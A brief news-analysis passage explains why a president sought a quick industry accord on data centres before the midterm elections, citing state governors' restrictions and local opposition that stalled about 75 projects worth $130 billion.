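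The midterm elections were five weeks away, and politicians had learned that voters disliked data centres. Lichtenberg reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved over the summer to pause or restrict them, and that local opposition had blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The president wanted to keep building, so he had reason to show that somebody was supervising the industry. An accord allowed him to do so before election day, because the companies could sign it at once without a vote in Congress.
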